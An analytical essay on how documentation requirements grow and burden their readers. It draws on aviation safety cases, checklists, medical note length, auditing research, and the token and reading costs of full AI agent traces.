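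A safety case is meant to find an aircraft's dangers. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and said it was full of errors and missed the key dangers. He blamed incompetence, complacency and cynicism. People had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for so long, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left many hazards unresolved but gave its customer the impression that the job was done. QinetiQ supported the sign-off without properly checking the work.

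The completed document made the aircraft look safer than anyone had shown it to be. Someone who saw a long list of hazards, with a manufacturer's analysis and an independent adviser's support, could reasonably suppose that a person had examined each one carefully. The layers of checking probably added to the false comfort, because everyone involved could assume that someone else had read the reports.

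Haddon-Cave thought a careful safety case would have exposed the fire risk and prevented the loss of XV230. But he wanted future safety cases to be shorter and easier to understand, and suggested calling them "risk cases", a name that doesn't imply the system is safe.

### How safety work piles up

Safety researchers use the term "safety clutter", which the speaker in WorkSafe Queensland's *Safety clutter and what to do about it* defines as an accumulation of safety work that does not contribute to the safety of operations. It includes meetings and job roles as well as documents.

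Some safety paperwork is duplication, as when a builder describes the same hazard on his employer's form and again on the client's. Some comes from applying a sensible rule too broadly. A company might require a written plan for work on a high roof, then demand the same plan from someone changing a light bulb. Procedures can also specify details that don't affect the risk, so workers must either follow them pointlessly or ignore them.

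Companies often respond to a serious accident with blanket requirements, which then apply to work where the original risk is absent, according to *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026) from AIHS, an Australian body for safety professionals. Other practices outlast their purpose, such as a policy that one safety coordinator said was "still there" although it no longer matched the work. The article also classes practices based on mistaken beliefs as clutter. One example is using a company's total number of recorded injuries to judge its risk of serious ones.

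New requirements are easy to add and hard to remove. According to myosh's *How organisations accumulate safety clutter and how to reduce it*, none of the organizations in one study required evidence before adding a safety activity. Managers face much the same choice as auditors, because a manager who abolishes a form saves everyone a little time but may take the blame for the next accident.

Nobody can easily tell which procedures are clutter. A check that prevents one disaster in 20 years will look useless to almost everyone who performs it, so workers' irritation is a poor guide to its value. A form that no longer matches the job, or that informs no decision anyone can name, is better evidence of clutter.

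### Answering for the process or the result

If people fill in forms because they must answer to someone, it might help to change what they answer for. Process accountability means justifying how you made a decision, while outcome accountability means answering for how it turned out. In their review of the experiments, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people think most carefully when they know in advance that they must explain themselves to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and about how they reasoned. It also helps if they don't know what that audience wants to hear.

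This supports asking people about their process, but a checklist is a strange way to do it, because the person filling it in knows that the audience wants a tick in every box. Auditors who complain about inspectors working from checklists describe much the same situation.

A later experiment gave more support to judging people by outcomes. In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty* (2017), Welton Chang, Tetlock and others ran a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand people. Forecasters who answered for their accuracy did better than those who answered for their methods, although those who answered for their methods shared knowledge that was more useful to others. Making forecasters answer for both kept some of both benefits. But forecasters soon learn whether they were right. The people responsible for the Nimrod believed they didn't need to look for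 the fire risk, partly because they had seen decades of good outcomes.

### When a checklist helps

The surgical studies suggest that a useful checklist is short. In announcing the 2009 results, Harvard School of Public Health stressed that such lists must be short, extremely simple and carefully tested in real use. In Copenhagen, teams typically spent about 40 seconds on the eight items due just before the incision, which left little time to discuss what might go wrong.

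People also need to use the list while they can still correct a mistake. If the surgical team counts sponges before closing the wound, the surgeon can look for a missing one, but a form completed afterwards can at best record that it is missing.

Each item on a checklist should lead to an action. For example, if a check shows that nobody has given the antibiotics, someone can give them. The hospital with the largest fall in infections had improved on this step. A box marked "risks considered" doesn't lead to any action. A request to approve an AI agent's next action has the same weakness if the person can click "yes" without looking at anything.

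Finally, someone has to watch the work at least some of the time, because no one can tell from the form alone whether the ticks are accurate. A hospital could observe a few operations each month, without warning, and compare them with the forms.

No trial has varied these conditions one at a time, so they are inferences from where checklists seemed to succeed or fail. Training and leadership may matter as much as the list. A program in 108 Michigan intensive care units cut the average rate of catheter bloodstream infections from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use, and it became famous for its checklist. But The Incidental Economist's *Why didn't checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* points out that the checklist was only one component of a complex program.

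## What happens to readers when the record grows?

The forms in the Copenhagen operating room were unreliable, but they were short. Doctors' notes have grown so long that they can cause problems even when they are accurate. They are also the easiest records to study, because hospitals store them as text and researchers can count the words and check which ones repeat earlier text.

The studies are mostly about progress notes, in which a doctor records the patient's condition, the examination findings and the next steps. The same note has to serve the doctor at the next visit, colleagues who take over, the insurer and possibly a court.

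### How medical notes grew

Rule, Bedrick and colleagues (2021), in *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade*, analyzed 2.7 million notes from 46 specialties at Oregon Health & Science University. The median note grew 60%, from 401 words in 2009 to 642 in 2018. They also compared about a million notes with the same author's previous note about the same patient. The share of words that the median note repeated from the earlier one, in the same order, rose from 47.9% in 2009 to 58.8% in 2018.

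As a rough estimate from multiplying those medians, a typical note went from about 190 repeated words and 210 new ones to about 380 repeated and 260 new. Repetition accounts for roughly three quarters of the growth, but doctors also wrote somewhat more new text.

Templates contributed far more text than copy and paste, which gets much of the blame for the growth of patient records. A template fills in standard wording or pulls in data, such as a medication list, from elsewhere in the patient's record. In 2018, 56% of the average note came from templates, 15% was copied, and clinicians typed the remaining 29%.

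Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022) found a similar amount of repetition in a larger study, *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*. They examined all 104 million notes that staff at Penn Medicine, a Philadelphia hospital group, wrote about adult patients from 2015 to 2020. They counted a word as duplicated if it belonged to a run of ten words that had already appeared in that patient's record. By this measure, 50.1% of the 33 billion words were duplicates. The method catches only exact copies, so it misses paraphrased text.

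In four common types of note, the duplicated share rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. I put less weight on that increase than on the overall figure, because some of the rise probably comes from the method. The collection starts in January 2015, so notes from that year had few earlier notes to match.

### Why doctors repeat themselves

American billing rules gave doctors one reason to write longer notes. Until 2021, the payment for an office visit depended partly on how many elements of the patient's history and examination the doctor recorded. Emergency departments had similar rules until 2023, and *Evaluating Billing Code Distributions in the Emergency Department* describes them as encouraging copying and rote box-checking. In Oregon, notes for visits billed at level 4 were 28% longer than those for level 3, which pays less. The extra length may not be padding, because more complicated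 patients need more explanation and the level 4 notes were slightly less repetitive.

Doctors write with lawsuits in mind for much the same reasons as auditors. New readers can also make notes longer. When one group of cancer specialists began letting patients read their notes, progress notes grew by about 500 characters, or five sentences, according to *Open notes sounds great, but will a provider's documentation change*. The specialists' first notes on new patients did not change significantly.

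Clinicians who joined more recently seem to write longer notes. Comparing notes written in the same year, Rule and colleagues estimated that a clinician who joined the Oregon hospital in 2018 wrote notes 26% longer than those of a similar clinician who joined in 2005. They could not explain the difference. Doctors still in training also wrote notes about 26% longer than other doctors did, but with less repetition.

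Steinkamp and colleagues think much of the copying is a sensible response to bad software. Most record systems require a separate document for each visit and each author. A doctor who wants colleagues to notice something important from three years ago can't pin it to the top of a shared page, so she copies it into today's note because few people will have time to look for the original. But her copy makes the record longer, which leaves the next doctor even less time to search it.

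Banning copying could make things worse for readers by spreading information across many short notes. Notes of telephone calls contain little repetition, but they average only 42 new words each, so a reader must open about a dozen to find 500 new words. By comparison, the notes that doctors write when they admit a patient to the hospital average 798 new words. Steinkamp and colleagues found that most types of note suffer from either duplication or what they call scatter, where a reader must open many notes to find the information.

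Notes on surgical operations largely avoid both problems, because each describes a single event and nobody has to keep it up to date. The log of one AI agent's run could have the same advantage. An agent that rewrites its whole progress report after every step would lose that advantage and produce something closer to a hospital's daily notes.

### How much can a doctor read?

The median patient record at Penn Medicine was 4,285 words long. A doctor who saw ten patients with records of that length would have about 43,000 words to review, or 85 single-spaced pages, spread over 691 notes. Reading them at 240 words a minute would take three hours.

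Even this understates the problem, because a few records are enormous. The mean length was 16,826 words, so ten patients chosen at random would have about 168,000 words between them on average, which would take nearly 12 hours to read. Doctors plainly don't read it all, so it matters whether they skip the right parts.

Steinkamp and colleagues argue that doctors who give up on a bloated record may repeat old tests or miss a result that needed follow-up. Copying can also spread a mistake until nobody can correct every version. Some templates insert normal examination findings by default, whether or not the doctor examined that part of the body.

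The evidence on how often any of this harms patients is much weaker than the evidence on length. Neither study connected long notes with patients' outcomes, and Rule and colleagues say that longer notes are not harmful in themselves. *Two Years After Coding Changes Sought to Decrease Documentation, Notes Remain 'Bloated'* (Bartelt, Joyce and colleagues, 2023) found that clinicians spent less time reviewing patients' records between 2020 and 2023, while the average note got longer. The study came from the research arm of Epic, the largest American supplier of medical-records software. Perhaps clinicians had become better at finding what they needed, or perhaps they just read less of the record.

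### What happened when the rules asked for less

On January 1, 2021, the American Medical Association (AMA) and the agency that runs Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people, stopped requiring doctors to record set elements of the patient's history and examination to justify a bill for an office visit. Doctors could instead choose the billing level by the time they spent or the complexity of their medical decisions. One aim of the change was to shorten the notes.

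*Early Changes in Billing and Notes After Evaluation and Management Guideline Change* (Apathy, Hare and colleagues, 2022) looked for the effect in the first months of 2021, using weekly data on more than 300,000 outpatient clinicians who used Epic's software. Billing changed at once, with the share of visits billed at level 5, the highest, rising 1.85 percentage points to 10.1%. Among dermatologists, the share billed at level 4 rose from 22% to 34%, according to a summary from Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. But the length of notes and the time clinicians spent on them did not change meaningfully.

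A few months may be too short for doctors to change how they write, so later studies matter more. Bartelt and colleagues studied 166,318 clinicians and 1.7 billion notes from May 2020 to April 2023. The average note grew 8.1%, from 4,628 to 5,002 characters, while the time spent writing it fell from 5.4 to 4.8 minutes.

*Physician Electronic Health Record Use* (Maisel, Thombley and colleagues, 2023), which followed 18,392 physicians in four specialties, found smaller savings. Documentation time per visit eventually fell by between 7 and 16 seconds, depending on the specialty. It had already been falling slightly before the rules changed, so the new rules may not have caused even that reduction.

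Templates probably explain part of this. As described earlier, an auditor leaves something out when the effort of writing it outweighs the risk of omitting it. With a template, the text is already there, so the doctor has to make an effort to delete it, and the deletion might look like an omission later. In *Impact of E/M Guidelines on Billing & Notes*, a presentation on the study, Apathy (2022) noted that a medical note is also a legal document, which the new billing rules did not change. He suggested giving doctors templates that matched the new rules.

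That suggestion has some support. About 40% of the clinicians in Bartelt and colleagues' study shortened their notes. Organizations whose notes got shorter also copied less text and used text-importing tools less, though this is only a correlation. But Rule and colleagues cite a study at several hospitals in which a standard template, along with some teaching, led trainee doctors to write shorter and better notes. That improvement required redesigning the form, whereas the 2021 change only allowed doctors to ignore parts of it.

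In Healio's *Billing code updates intended to reduce EHR time* (2022), Christine Sinsky, a vice president of the AMA, called note length and documentation time imperfect measures of burden, because the old rules also required the mental effort of "counting up organ systems". *E/M changes have led to more clinically meaningful documentation* (Robeznieks, 2025) reports that primary care doctors later told researchers the time they spent on these notes had become more "clinically meaningful". The AMA helped design the new rules and paid for that survey, so it isn't a neutral party. Still, I think Sinsky has a point about writers. A doctor can be happier writing a 640-word note if she no longer has to count anything, but that doesn't reduce the amount her colleague has to read.

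### Do AI scribes make notes longer?

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the note, with almost no effort from the doctor. The evidence so far is mixed on whether notes grow quickly as a result.

*Evaluation of an Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation Platform for Clinicians* (2025) compared the three months before and after 92 clinicians started using an AI scribe. Time spent on notes fell from 6.2 to 5.3 minutes per appointment. The average progress note grew about 5%, from 5,683 to 5,961 characters. The study had no control group, and notes were already getting longer.

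By contrast, *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (2026) found that notes written with a scribe in an emergency department were 690 characters shorter than those written without one, after adjusting for factors such as the patient's age and the urgency of the case. With the scribe, doctors spent 73 fewer seconds per patient on documentation during their shifts, but 9 more seconds afterwards. The notes without a scribe averaged about 11,000 characters, so there was more to cut than in an ordinary clinic. Doctors may also have used the scribe for simpler cases in ways the adjustment missed.

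How doctors edit the drafts may matter more in the long run. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* (2026) counted the edits that 20 doctors in another emergency department made to a scribe's drafts for 248 patients. The median draft had 168 words, and doctors typically added 50 words and deleted none. There may have been little to delete because the drafts were short. But if doctors only ever add to a draft, the software's settings will determine the minimum length of the note.

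Longer records aren't always worse. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (2026), assessors compared 18 pairs of notes, each pair with one note by an AI and one by a clinician on the same appointment. They rated the AI's notes higher for thoroughness (4.56 out of 5, against 3.94) and found them better organized, but rated them slightly lower for accuracy (4.67 against 4.83). Eighteen pairs are too few to give these differences much weight, but a reader could reasonably prefer a somewhat longer note that leaves less out.

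### Irrelevant details can weaken a warning

Extra material takes time to read, and psychologists have found that it can also change what readers conclude, even when they have read everything. In the dilution effect, irrelevant information makes people's judgments less extreme than the relevant evidence alone would.

In *Implications of Seemingly Irrelevant Evidence in Audit Judgment*, Hackenbrack (1992) had auditors read a case about a client and judge how much its exposure to fraud had changed. According to Perry (2015), in *A Reexamination of the Dilution of Auditor Misstatement Risk Assessments*, the auditors saw a smaller change when the case mixed irrelevant facts with the relevant ones. When the relevant facts pointed to greater exposure, irrelevant facts that made the client look good or bad had a stronger effect than neutral ones.

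The usual explanation is that auditors compare the client with their mental picture of a fraudulent company. Each detail that doesn't fit the picture makes the client seem less fraudulent, even if honest and fraudulent companies are equally likely to have that detail.

*Mitigating the Dilution Effect in Auditors' Judgments Using a Frequency Response Mode* (Eilifsen, Kochetova and Messier, 2017) gives some idea of how large the effect can be. The participants were 108 graduate auditing students in Norway, 70 of whom already worked as auditors. They read about a client with three warning signs of fraud and estimated how likely fraud was. Then they received three more facts, which experienced managers had mostly classified as irrelevant to fraud, and estimated again.

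When the extra facts were favorable to the client, the average estimate of the likelihood of fraud fell by 25 percentage points. It fell by only 8 points among participants who answered with frequencies (how many such companies out of a group would be fraudulent) instead of a probability. The 25-point drop is worrying because a dishonest client has a strong incentive to give its auditor plenty of favorable facts.

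It is also open to question because the managers often disagreed about which facts mattered, so some participants may have had sensible reasons to change their minds. Eilifsen and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 63 participants who had rated all the extra facts as irrelevant. Among them, those who received favorable facts and answered with probabilities still moved their estimates by an average of 23 points, though this measure counts changes in either direction.

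A second experiment, with 110 participants, used facts that were more obviously irrelevant. No group's average estimate moved by more than about 2 points. These participants had more audit experience, but the researchers found no sign that experience made a difference. It seems more likely that people can ignore a plainly irrelevant detail but have trouble ignoring one that is reassuring and sounds as if it might be relevant.

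A checklist may make this harder. In *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect*, Wood (2012) gave 140 auditors from four large firms a case about a college textbook publisher. Some versions included six irrelevant facts, such as that the company had eliminated one of its 11 holidays. About half the auditors also had to tick yes or no for each item on a list of fraud warning signs. Everyone then rated the risk of fraud from 0 to 9.

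| Average fraud-risk rating | Relevant facts only | Irrelevant facts added |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-risk client, no checklist | 5.61 | 5.37 |
| Lower-risk client, checklist | 5.58 | 4.82 |
| Higher-risk client, no checklist | 6.07 | 6.60 |
| Higher-risk client, checklist | 7.00 | 6.50 |

Irrelevant facts lowered the ratings given by auditors with the checklist by an average of 0.63 points, but made no significant difference to the ratings given by the others. Wood suggests that the checklist gave auditors a ready-made picture of a fraudulent company, so they treated anything not on the list as evidence in the client's favor. The groups had only 15 to 20 people each, and the difference between auditors with and without the checklist was barely significant (p = 0.040 on a one-sided test). I think this result justifies testing checklists, but not yet dropping them.

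Researchers disagree about how general the dilution effect is. In *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction* (2022), Highhouse, Freier and colleagues asked 796 people to predict students' grades, with or without irrelevant details such as the student describing himself as cheerful. They published their plan in advance and found no dilution. But *The Moral Dilution Effect* (2025) reports four studies with 2,535 people in which irrelevant details softened judgments of both good and bad characters, though the effect was more robust for the bad ones.

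Experience may protect some readers. Perry describes a 1999 study by Sandra Shelton in which irrelevant information affected the judgments of seniors, a fairly junior grade of auditor, but not those of managers and partners. Perry also reports that time pressure reduced the effect of irrelevant information in experiments by Steven Glover, apparently because auditors in a hurry focused on what mattered. So giving a reviewer more time with a cluttered file might help less than expected.

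In an AI agent's report, the risky details are probably the reassuring ones. A reader will easily ignore how many milliseconds a search took, but a paragraph about how carefully the agent checked the supplier names might make a mismatch in the amounts look less serious, even though that check has nothing to do with the amounts.

### Rare problems are easy to miss

A second problem for readers is that most entries in a complete record describe something that went fine, and people often miss what they are searching for when it is rare.

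Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with visual searches, in which people look for a target among other objects. Most earlier laboratory studies had put a target in at least half of the searches, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026). When Wolfe's team made targets rare, people missed a much larger share of them. Later work found the same tendency in trained radiologists and airport security staff.

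When a target is present in 10% of searches or fewer, untrained people may miss 40% or more of the targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017). Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) point out in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that in real cancer screening and baggage checks, targets turn up in well under 1% of cases.

People may miss rare items because repeatedly finding nothing makes them quicker to decide that nothing is there. They may also get bored and stop paying attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared either 10% or 50% of the time and tracked when their attention drifted. They attribute most misses of the rarer targets to drifting attention.

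If this applies to written records, adding harmless entries could hide the bad ones. Suppose an agent's record has 50 entries and five contain mistakes, or one in ten. If the software also logs 4,950 routine steps, the proportion falls to one in a thousand. The reader then has more to get through and less reason to expect a mistake in the next entry.

Simple remedies have mostly failed in the laboratory. Wolfe's team tried seven, including having two people search together and forcing people to answer more slowly. The only one that helped people find more of the rare targets was giving them short bursts of searches in which targets were common, with feedback on how they had done. But they also raised more false alarms, which are a problem in a hospital and would be in an audit.

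I'm less sure how well these results carry over to reading. In the experiments, people look at a picture and decide quickly whether it contains the target. Someone reading a log can search for the word "error", sort the entries by cost, or go straight to the payments. Those methods work when the reader knows what a mistake would look like, but they don't help much if an agent opened last year's payment file by mistake, since that entry would look like all the others.

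### More to check in the same time

The third problem is that a reviewer with limited time finds a smaller share of the mistakes when the record is too long to finish. Suppose she has an hour, reads 240 words a minute and notices 80% of the mistakes in whatever she reads. She can read 14,400 words, so if the record is 10,000 words long, she will find about 80% of the mistakes. If it has 43,000 words, like the records of the doctor's ten patients, she will read a third of it and find about 27%, assuming that the mistakes are spread evenly. She could skim the whole record instead, but she would presumably notice less on each page.

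Programmers know this problem from code review, in which one programmer reads another's changes before they go into the product. A common rule of thumb is to keep each change to a few hundred lines at most, so that the reviewer can follow all of it. When a change is large, reviewers are tempted to skim it and approve.

It's hard to tell from review records alone how much the size of a change causes reviewers to miss faults. If they find fewer faults per line in large changes, they may be tired, but large changes may also contain more routine lines without faults. Splitting a change can also cause problems, because a reviewer who sees only one piece at a time can miss a fault in how the pieces fit together, just as a doctor can miss the course of an illness when it is spread across dozens of telephone notes.

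The calculation also assumes that the reviewer reads from the beginning until her time runs out, which an experienced reviewer wouldn't do. An audit partner knows which estimates tend to go wrong and checks those first. If most of the mistakes are in the third of the file she chooses to read, she may find nearly all of them without reading the rest.

None of the experiments shows how well people can do this with a large file. Wood's auditors finished in about 25 minutes, and she notes that a real assessment would involve far more data and take hours over several days. Auditors could do worse under those conditions because they tire, or better because after a week with a client they know where to look.

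Readers need a familiar layout to skip well. An auditor can go straight to the memo on bad debts because every file has one in roughly the same place. Agents choose their own steps, so two runs of the same task may differ widely, and a reviewer who has read a hundred traces may still not know which part of the next one to open.

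## What does a full agent trace cost to produce, store and read?

A full-trace requirement can involve recording the run, having the agent explain it, storing the result and reading it. For a run of ordinary length, recording and storage cost a few cents at most, and the explanations cost about a dollar. Reading everything takes a person several hours, and a reviewer who doesn't know which part of the trace to open may have to read all of it.

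### Recording a run and explaining it

Passive logging uses almost no tokens, because the software around the agent copies messages it would have passed along anyway. *ClawTrace* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a logger that responds to eight kinds of event, such as the start of a tool call or the launch of another agent. It keeps records in memory and sends them to a server when the agent shuts down. A conventional program then condenses each run into a summary of about 1.5 kilobytes, which lists the most expensive steps, repeated tool calls and failures. The agent's model does not read the records or the summary while it works.

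Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, logged runs from outside the agent by sending its requests through a relay. The relay kept a copy of each request and passed it to the model with its content unchanged.

A written rationale costs more, because providers charge their highest rate for text that the model generates. The rationale then becomes part of the context, the text the model reads before each step. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines a coding agent whose software sent the whole history back to the model in every round. With that setup, the company pays for the rationale for step 1 again at every later step.

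### A worked example

Suppose a run has T steps and a rule makes the agent write r extra tokens at each one. The extra output is rT. The model reads the first rationale again at each of the T − 1 remaining steps, the second at T − 2 steps, and so on down to the last, which it never reads again. The extra input is therefore:

r × [(T − 1) + (T − 2) + … + 1] = rT(T − 1)/2

An agent that writes an extra 300 tokens of rationale (about 225 words) at each of 60 steps produces 18,000 tokens of output and 531,000 tokens of re-reading. At 60 tokens a second, writing the rationales adds five minutes. That speed is realistic for a leading model. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, lists a speed of 62.2 tokens a second on its model page *Claude Fable 5.1*.

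The re-reading should add little delay. Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* that generating new text took up 91% to 98.6% of the models' processing time when the system could reuse its earlier work on the context.

Re-reading makes up a larger share of the tokens in longer runs, because the amount of writing grows in proportion to the number of steps while re-reading grows with the square of that number. A run of 120 steps would have 36,000 tokens of rationales, twice as many as a 60-step run, and about 2.1 million tokens of re-reading, four times as many.

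### The bill at current prices

The cost of re-reading depends on caching, a discount for text that the model has already processed. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (Weinberger and Hozez, 2026) gives a general formula for the bill, which adds up the cost of every request and any charges for tools. The cost of a request is the sum of its new input, text written to the cache, text read from the cache and output, each multiplied by its own price.

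GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.40 per million tokens read from the cache, according to OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the same input and output prices for Fable 5.2, but $0.20 per million tokens for cache reads. Writing to Astra's cache costs $10 per million tokens. The table assumes the same price for Fable 5.2 because Anthropic's *Pricing* prices writes to its shortest-lived cache at 1.25 times the input price.

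| Extra cost of rationales in a 60-step run, in cents | Either model, no caching | GPT-6.2 Astra, cached | Claude Fable 5.2, cached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the rationales | 72.0 | 72.0 | 72.0 |
| Putting them in the cache | 0 | 17.7 | 17.7 |
| Reading them again | 424.8 | 20.5 | 10.3 |
| Total | 496.8 | 110.2 | 100.0 |

Re-reading accounts for most of the $4.97 cost without caching. Caching cuts the total to about a dollar, most of which is the cost of writing the rationales.

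Bai and colleagues broke down the whole cost of runs by an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found instead that cache reads were the largest cost at every stage. The two results are compatible because much of what an agent re-reads is tool output, which is not billed at the output price because the model did not write it.

Without caching, re-reading the rationales costs more than writing them in runs longer than 11 steps. At the cached prices, re-reading costs more only after about 200 steps with Astra and 400 with Fable 5.2.

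Summarising old context reduces how much text the model re-reads. Suppose after step 30 the software replaces the first 30 rationales, 9,000 tokens in all, with a 900-token summary. The extra input falls from 531,000 tokens to 288,000, and the uncached bill falls from $4.97 to about $3, plus a few cents for making the summary.

With caching, the same summary could lose money. The discount applies only while the beginning of the context stays the same, so if old text is replaced, the provider must process everything after it again. On Astra, the summary saves about 10 cents of re-reading, but if 40,000 tokens follow the replaced text, caching them again costs 40 cents. Summarising makes more sense when it also removes bulky tool output. Another option is to shorten new text before it enters the context, so that the earlier text never changes. *CoACT* (2026) describes this approach for tool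 output.

An agent can also lose the caching discount while it waits for a person. Anthropic's cheapest cache lasts five minutes. If an agent with 75,000 tokens of context stops for approval and the reviewer answers ten minutes later, reloading the context costs about 75 cents, compared with 1.5 cents to read it from the cache. If a rule makes the agent stop several times in a run to explain itself to someone, reloading the context could therefore cost more than writing the explanations. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell longer-lasting caches at a higher price.

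The cost of a task can rise even when prices fall. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 cost 20% more per task than Fable 5, although Anthropic had cut the price of cache reads by 75%.

### How long are the traces?

Sixty steps is a fairly long run compared with those in published tests. Yuan, Nayak and colleagues tested agents built on two mid-sized open models on five sets of tasks. Most combinations of model and task set averaged between 12 and 62 turns, each consisting of one or more tool calls and their results. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, the context reached 69,000 to 80,000 tokens on average and 166,000 at most. *Turning Interaction History into Execution State* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Bouzenia and Pradel of 120 runs by three coding agents. The runs contained 2,822 exchanges with the model, or about 24 per run.

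A few runs are far longer than average. One model, with its reasoning switched off, took 786 turns on a data-analysis task. Across that set of tasks, it tried to edit files 2,757 times and failed 95.4% of the time, which means much of the trace is the same kind of failure repeated.

The choice of tools also affects how many actions a trace records. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) reports that one model's median run fell from 47 actions to 31 when the researchers replaced its full set of tools with a command line. With the command line, the model wrote larger pieces of code at a time.

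Companies can't easily predict the length of a run either. Bai and colleagues gave eight models the same 500 programming problems four times each, and the most expensive attempt at a problem typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. The models also estimated their token use in advance, but their estimates were consistently too low and only loosely related to what they actually used.

### What fills them?

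Tool output takes up the largest share of the context, according to *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which examined real users' runs with models including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic estimates that an average web page takes about 2,500 tokens and a research paper in PDF form about 125,000, so one paper could fill more than half of a 200,000-token trace.

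Repetition makes traces longer. Among the more expensive models that Bai and colleagues tested, about half of the file actions were on files the agent had already opened or edited. Some loggers add further repetition by saving every request to the model in full, including the history repeated in each one. If a run's context grows evenly to 75,000 tokens over 60 steps, the saved requests contain about 2.3 million tokens, roughly 30 times the length of the final context. Saving only what is new at each step avoids this duplication without losing any information.

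Reasoning makes up much of what the agent itself writes. Yuan, Nayak and colleagues tested two models and found that it accounted for 46% to 68% of one's output and 29% to 41% of the other's. But a company can record only the reasoning that the provider reveals. Zeng and colleagues tested six leading models and could see the full reasoning only for Kimi-K3. They could see a summary for Gemini 3.1 Pro and no reasoning for the Claude models, so a company required to record every step would still have gaps in its traces.

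### How long does reading take?

At three quarters of a word per token, a 200,000-token trace contains about 150,000 words. Someone reading 238 words a minute would need ten and a half hours to read it. A 75,000-token trace, about the average for SWE-bench Pro, would take four hours.

The 60 rationales in the worked example come to 13,500 words, or 57 minutes of reading. If the finance manager's time costs her company $60 an hour, reading them costs about 50 times as much as producing them, and that ratio grows as token prices fall.

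These times are rough because a trace is not ordinary prose. A reader can search it or skip a long file listing at a glance, but she might spend several minutes on one payment record. *The Agent Trace That's Too Big to Debug*, a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, describes an engineer who scrolls through a trace of 40 tool calls and 200,000 tokens for ten minutes before finding the step where the agent chose the wrong tool. The story is an illustration, not a measurement, but it plausibly describes how people use traces after something has gone wrong. The finance manager has a harder task because she doesn't know whether there is a mistake to find.

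Current agents can produce far more text than anyone could read. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 can work for days and coordinate more than a thousand other agents. If a thousand agents each left a trace of only 20,000 tokens, one person would need about 1,050 hours to read them all, or half a year of full-time work.

### How much of the text is unnecessary?

Zeng and colleagues tried to measure how much of an agent's output it could have done without. They had a language model mark four kinds of waste in each trace:

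- repeating information that was already in the context;
- fetching the same information twice;
- padding, such as announcing an action immediately before doing it;
- detours that looked reasonable at the time but contributed nothing in the end.

About 18% of output tokens fell into one of these groups. Detours made up most of the waste for nearly every model. They are hard to avoid because an agent often can't know an approach will fail until it tries it.

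To check whether the marked text was unnecessary, the researchers deleted some of Kimi-K3's reasoning partway through its tasks and then let it continue. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, and MCP-Atlas, where the agent must navigate many unfamiliar tools.

| Reasoning deleted | SWE-bench Verified, tasks solved | MCP-Atlas, tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 65.0% |
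| Repetition and padding (41% and 46% of the text) | 89.5% | 62.3% |
| All of it | 73.0% | 56.0% |

Much of the agent's reasoning was evidently unnecessary, but it did need some of it. The deletions didn't save money in this experiment, because the model had already generated the text and a second model had to read it to decide what to remove.

A separate test on MCP-Atlas suggests more caution about deleting the marked text. When the researchers deleted it from the first turn only, typically 111 tokens, the success rate fell from 75.3% to 65.6%. Nine tasks went from solved to unsolved, and none went the other way. Seemingly needless repetition at the start of a task may help the agent settle on a plan.

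Weinberger and Hozez, of the company PointFive, studied the waste people cause by asking models to think more. They ran seven models on 24 coding tasks with different instructions, 4,644 runs in all. Asking a model to develop several approaches and compare them multiplied its reasoning by 2.4 to 7.4 but did not improve the success rate, which was 96.5% with the ordinary instructions and 95.2% with the request for alternatives.

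Asking for deeper thinking produced up to 2.2 times as much reasoning text, but typically no additional hypotheses, evidence or checks. Demands for certainty led agents to recheck facts they had already settled, and one agent reran a test suite six times after it had passed. Making the instructions longer by repeating the task word for word had almost no effect on cost, so the extra work came from what the instructions asked for rather than their length.

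The agents already solved nearly all of these tasks, so extra thought could not have helped much. The results are better evidence that such instructions cost money than that they never improve difficult work.

### Do required explanations pay for themselves?

Some of what an agent writes clearly improves its work. Deleting all of Kimi-K3's reasoning lowered its score on SWE-bench Verified by 16 percentage points. Reasoning can also shorten a run. The model that averaged 109 turns on data-analysis tasks without reasoning needed 18 with it.

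More reasoning eventually stops helping, though. When Zeng and colleagues raised Kimi-K3's reasoning setting from low to high, its success rate rose from 69.7% to 78.4%. Raising the setting to the maximum used another 0.8 million tokens without any measurable improvement.

All of this concerns reasoning that the agent uses to decide what to do. An explanation for the record serves a different purpose, and the agent may write it after deciding. Much of it could resemble what Zeng and colleagues classed as padding, such as a sentence saying that the agent will now open the payment file, followed by a log entry showing that it did. Requiring the agent to prove each step correct could also trigger the needless checking that Weinberger and Hozez saw when they demanded certainty.

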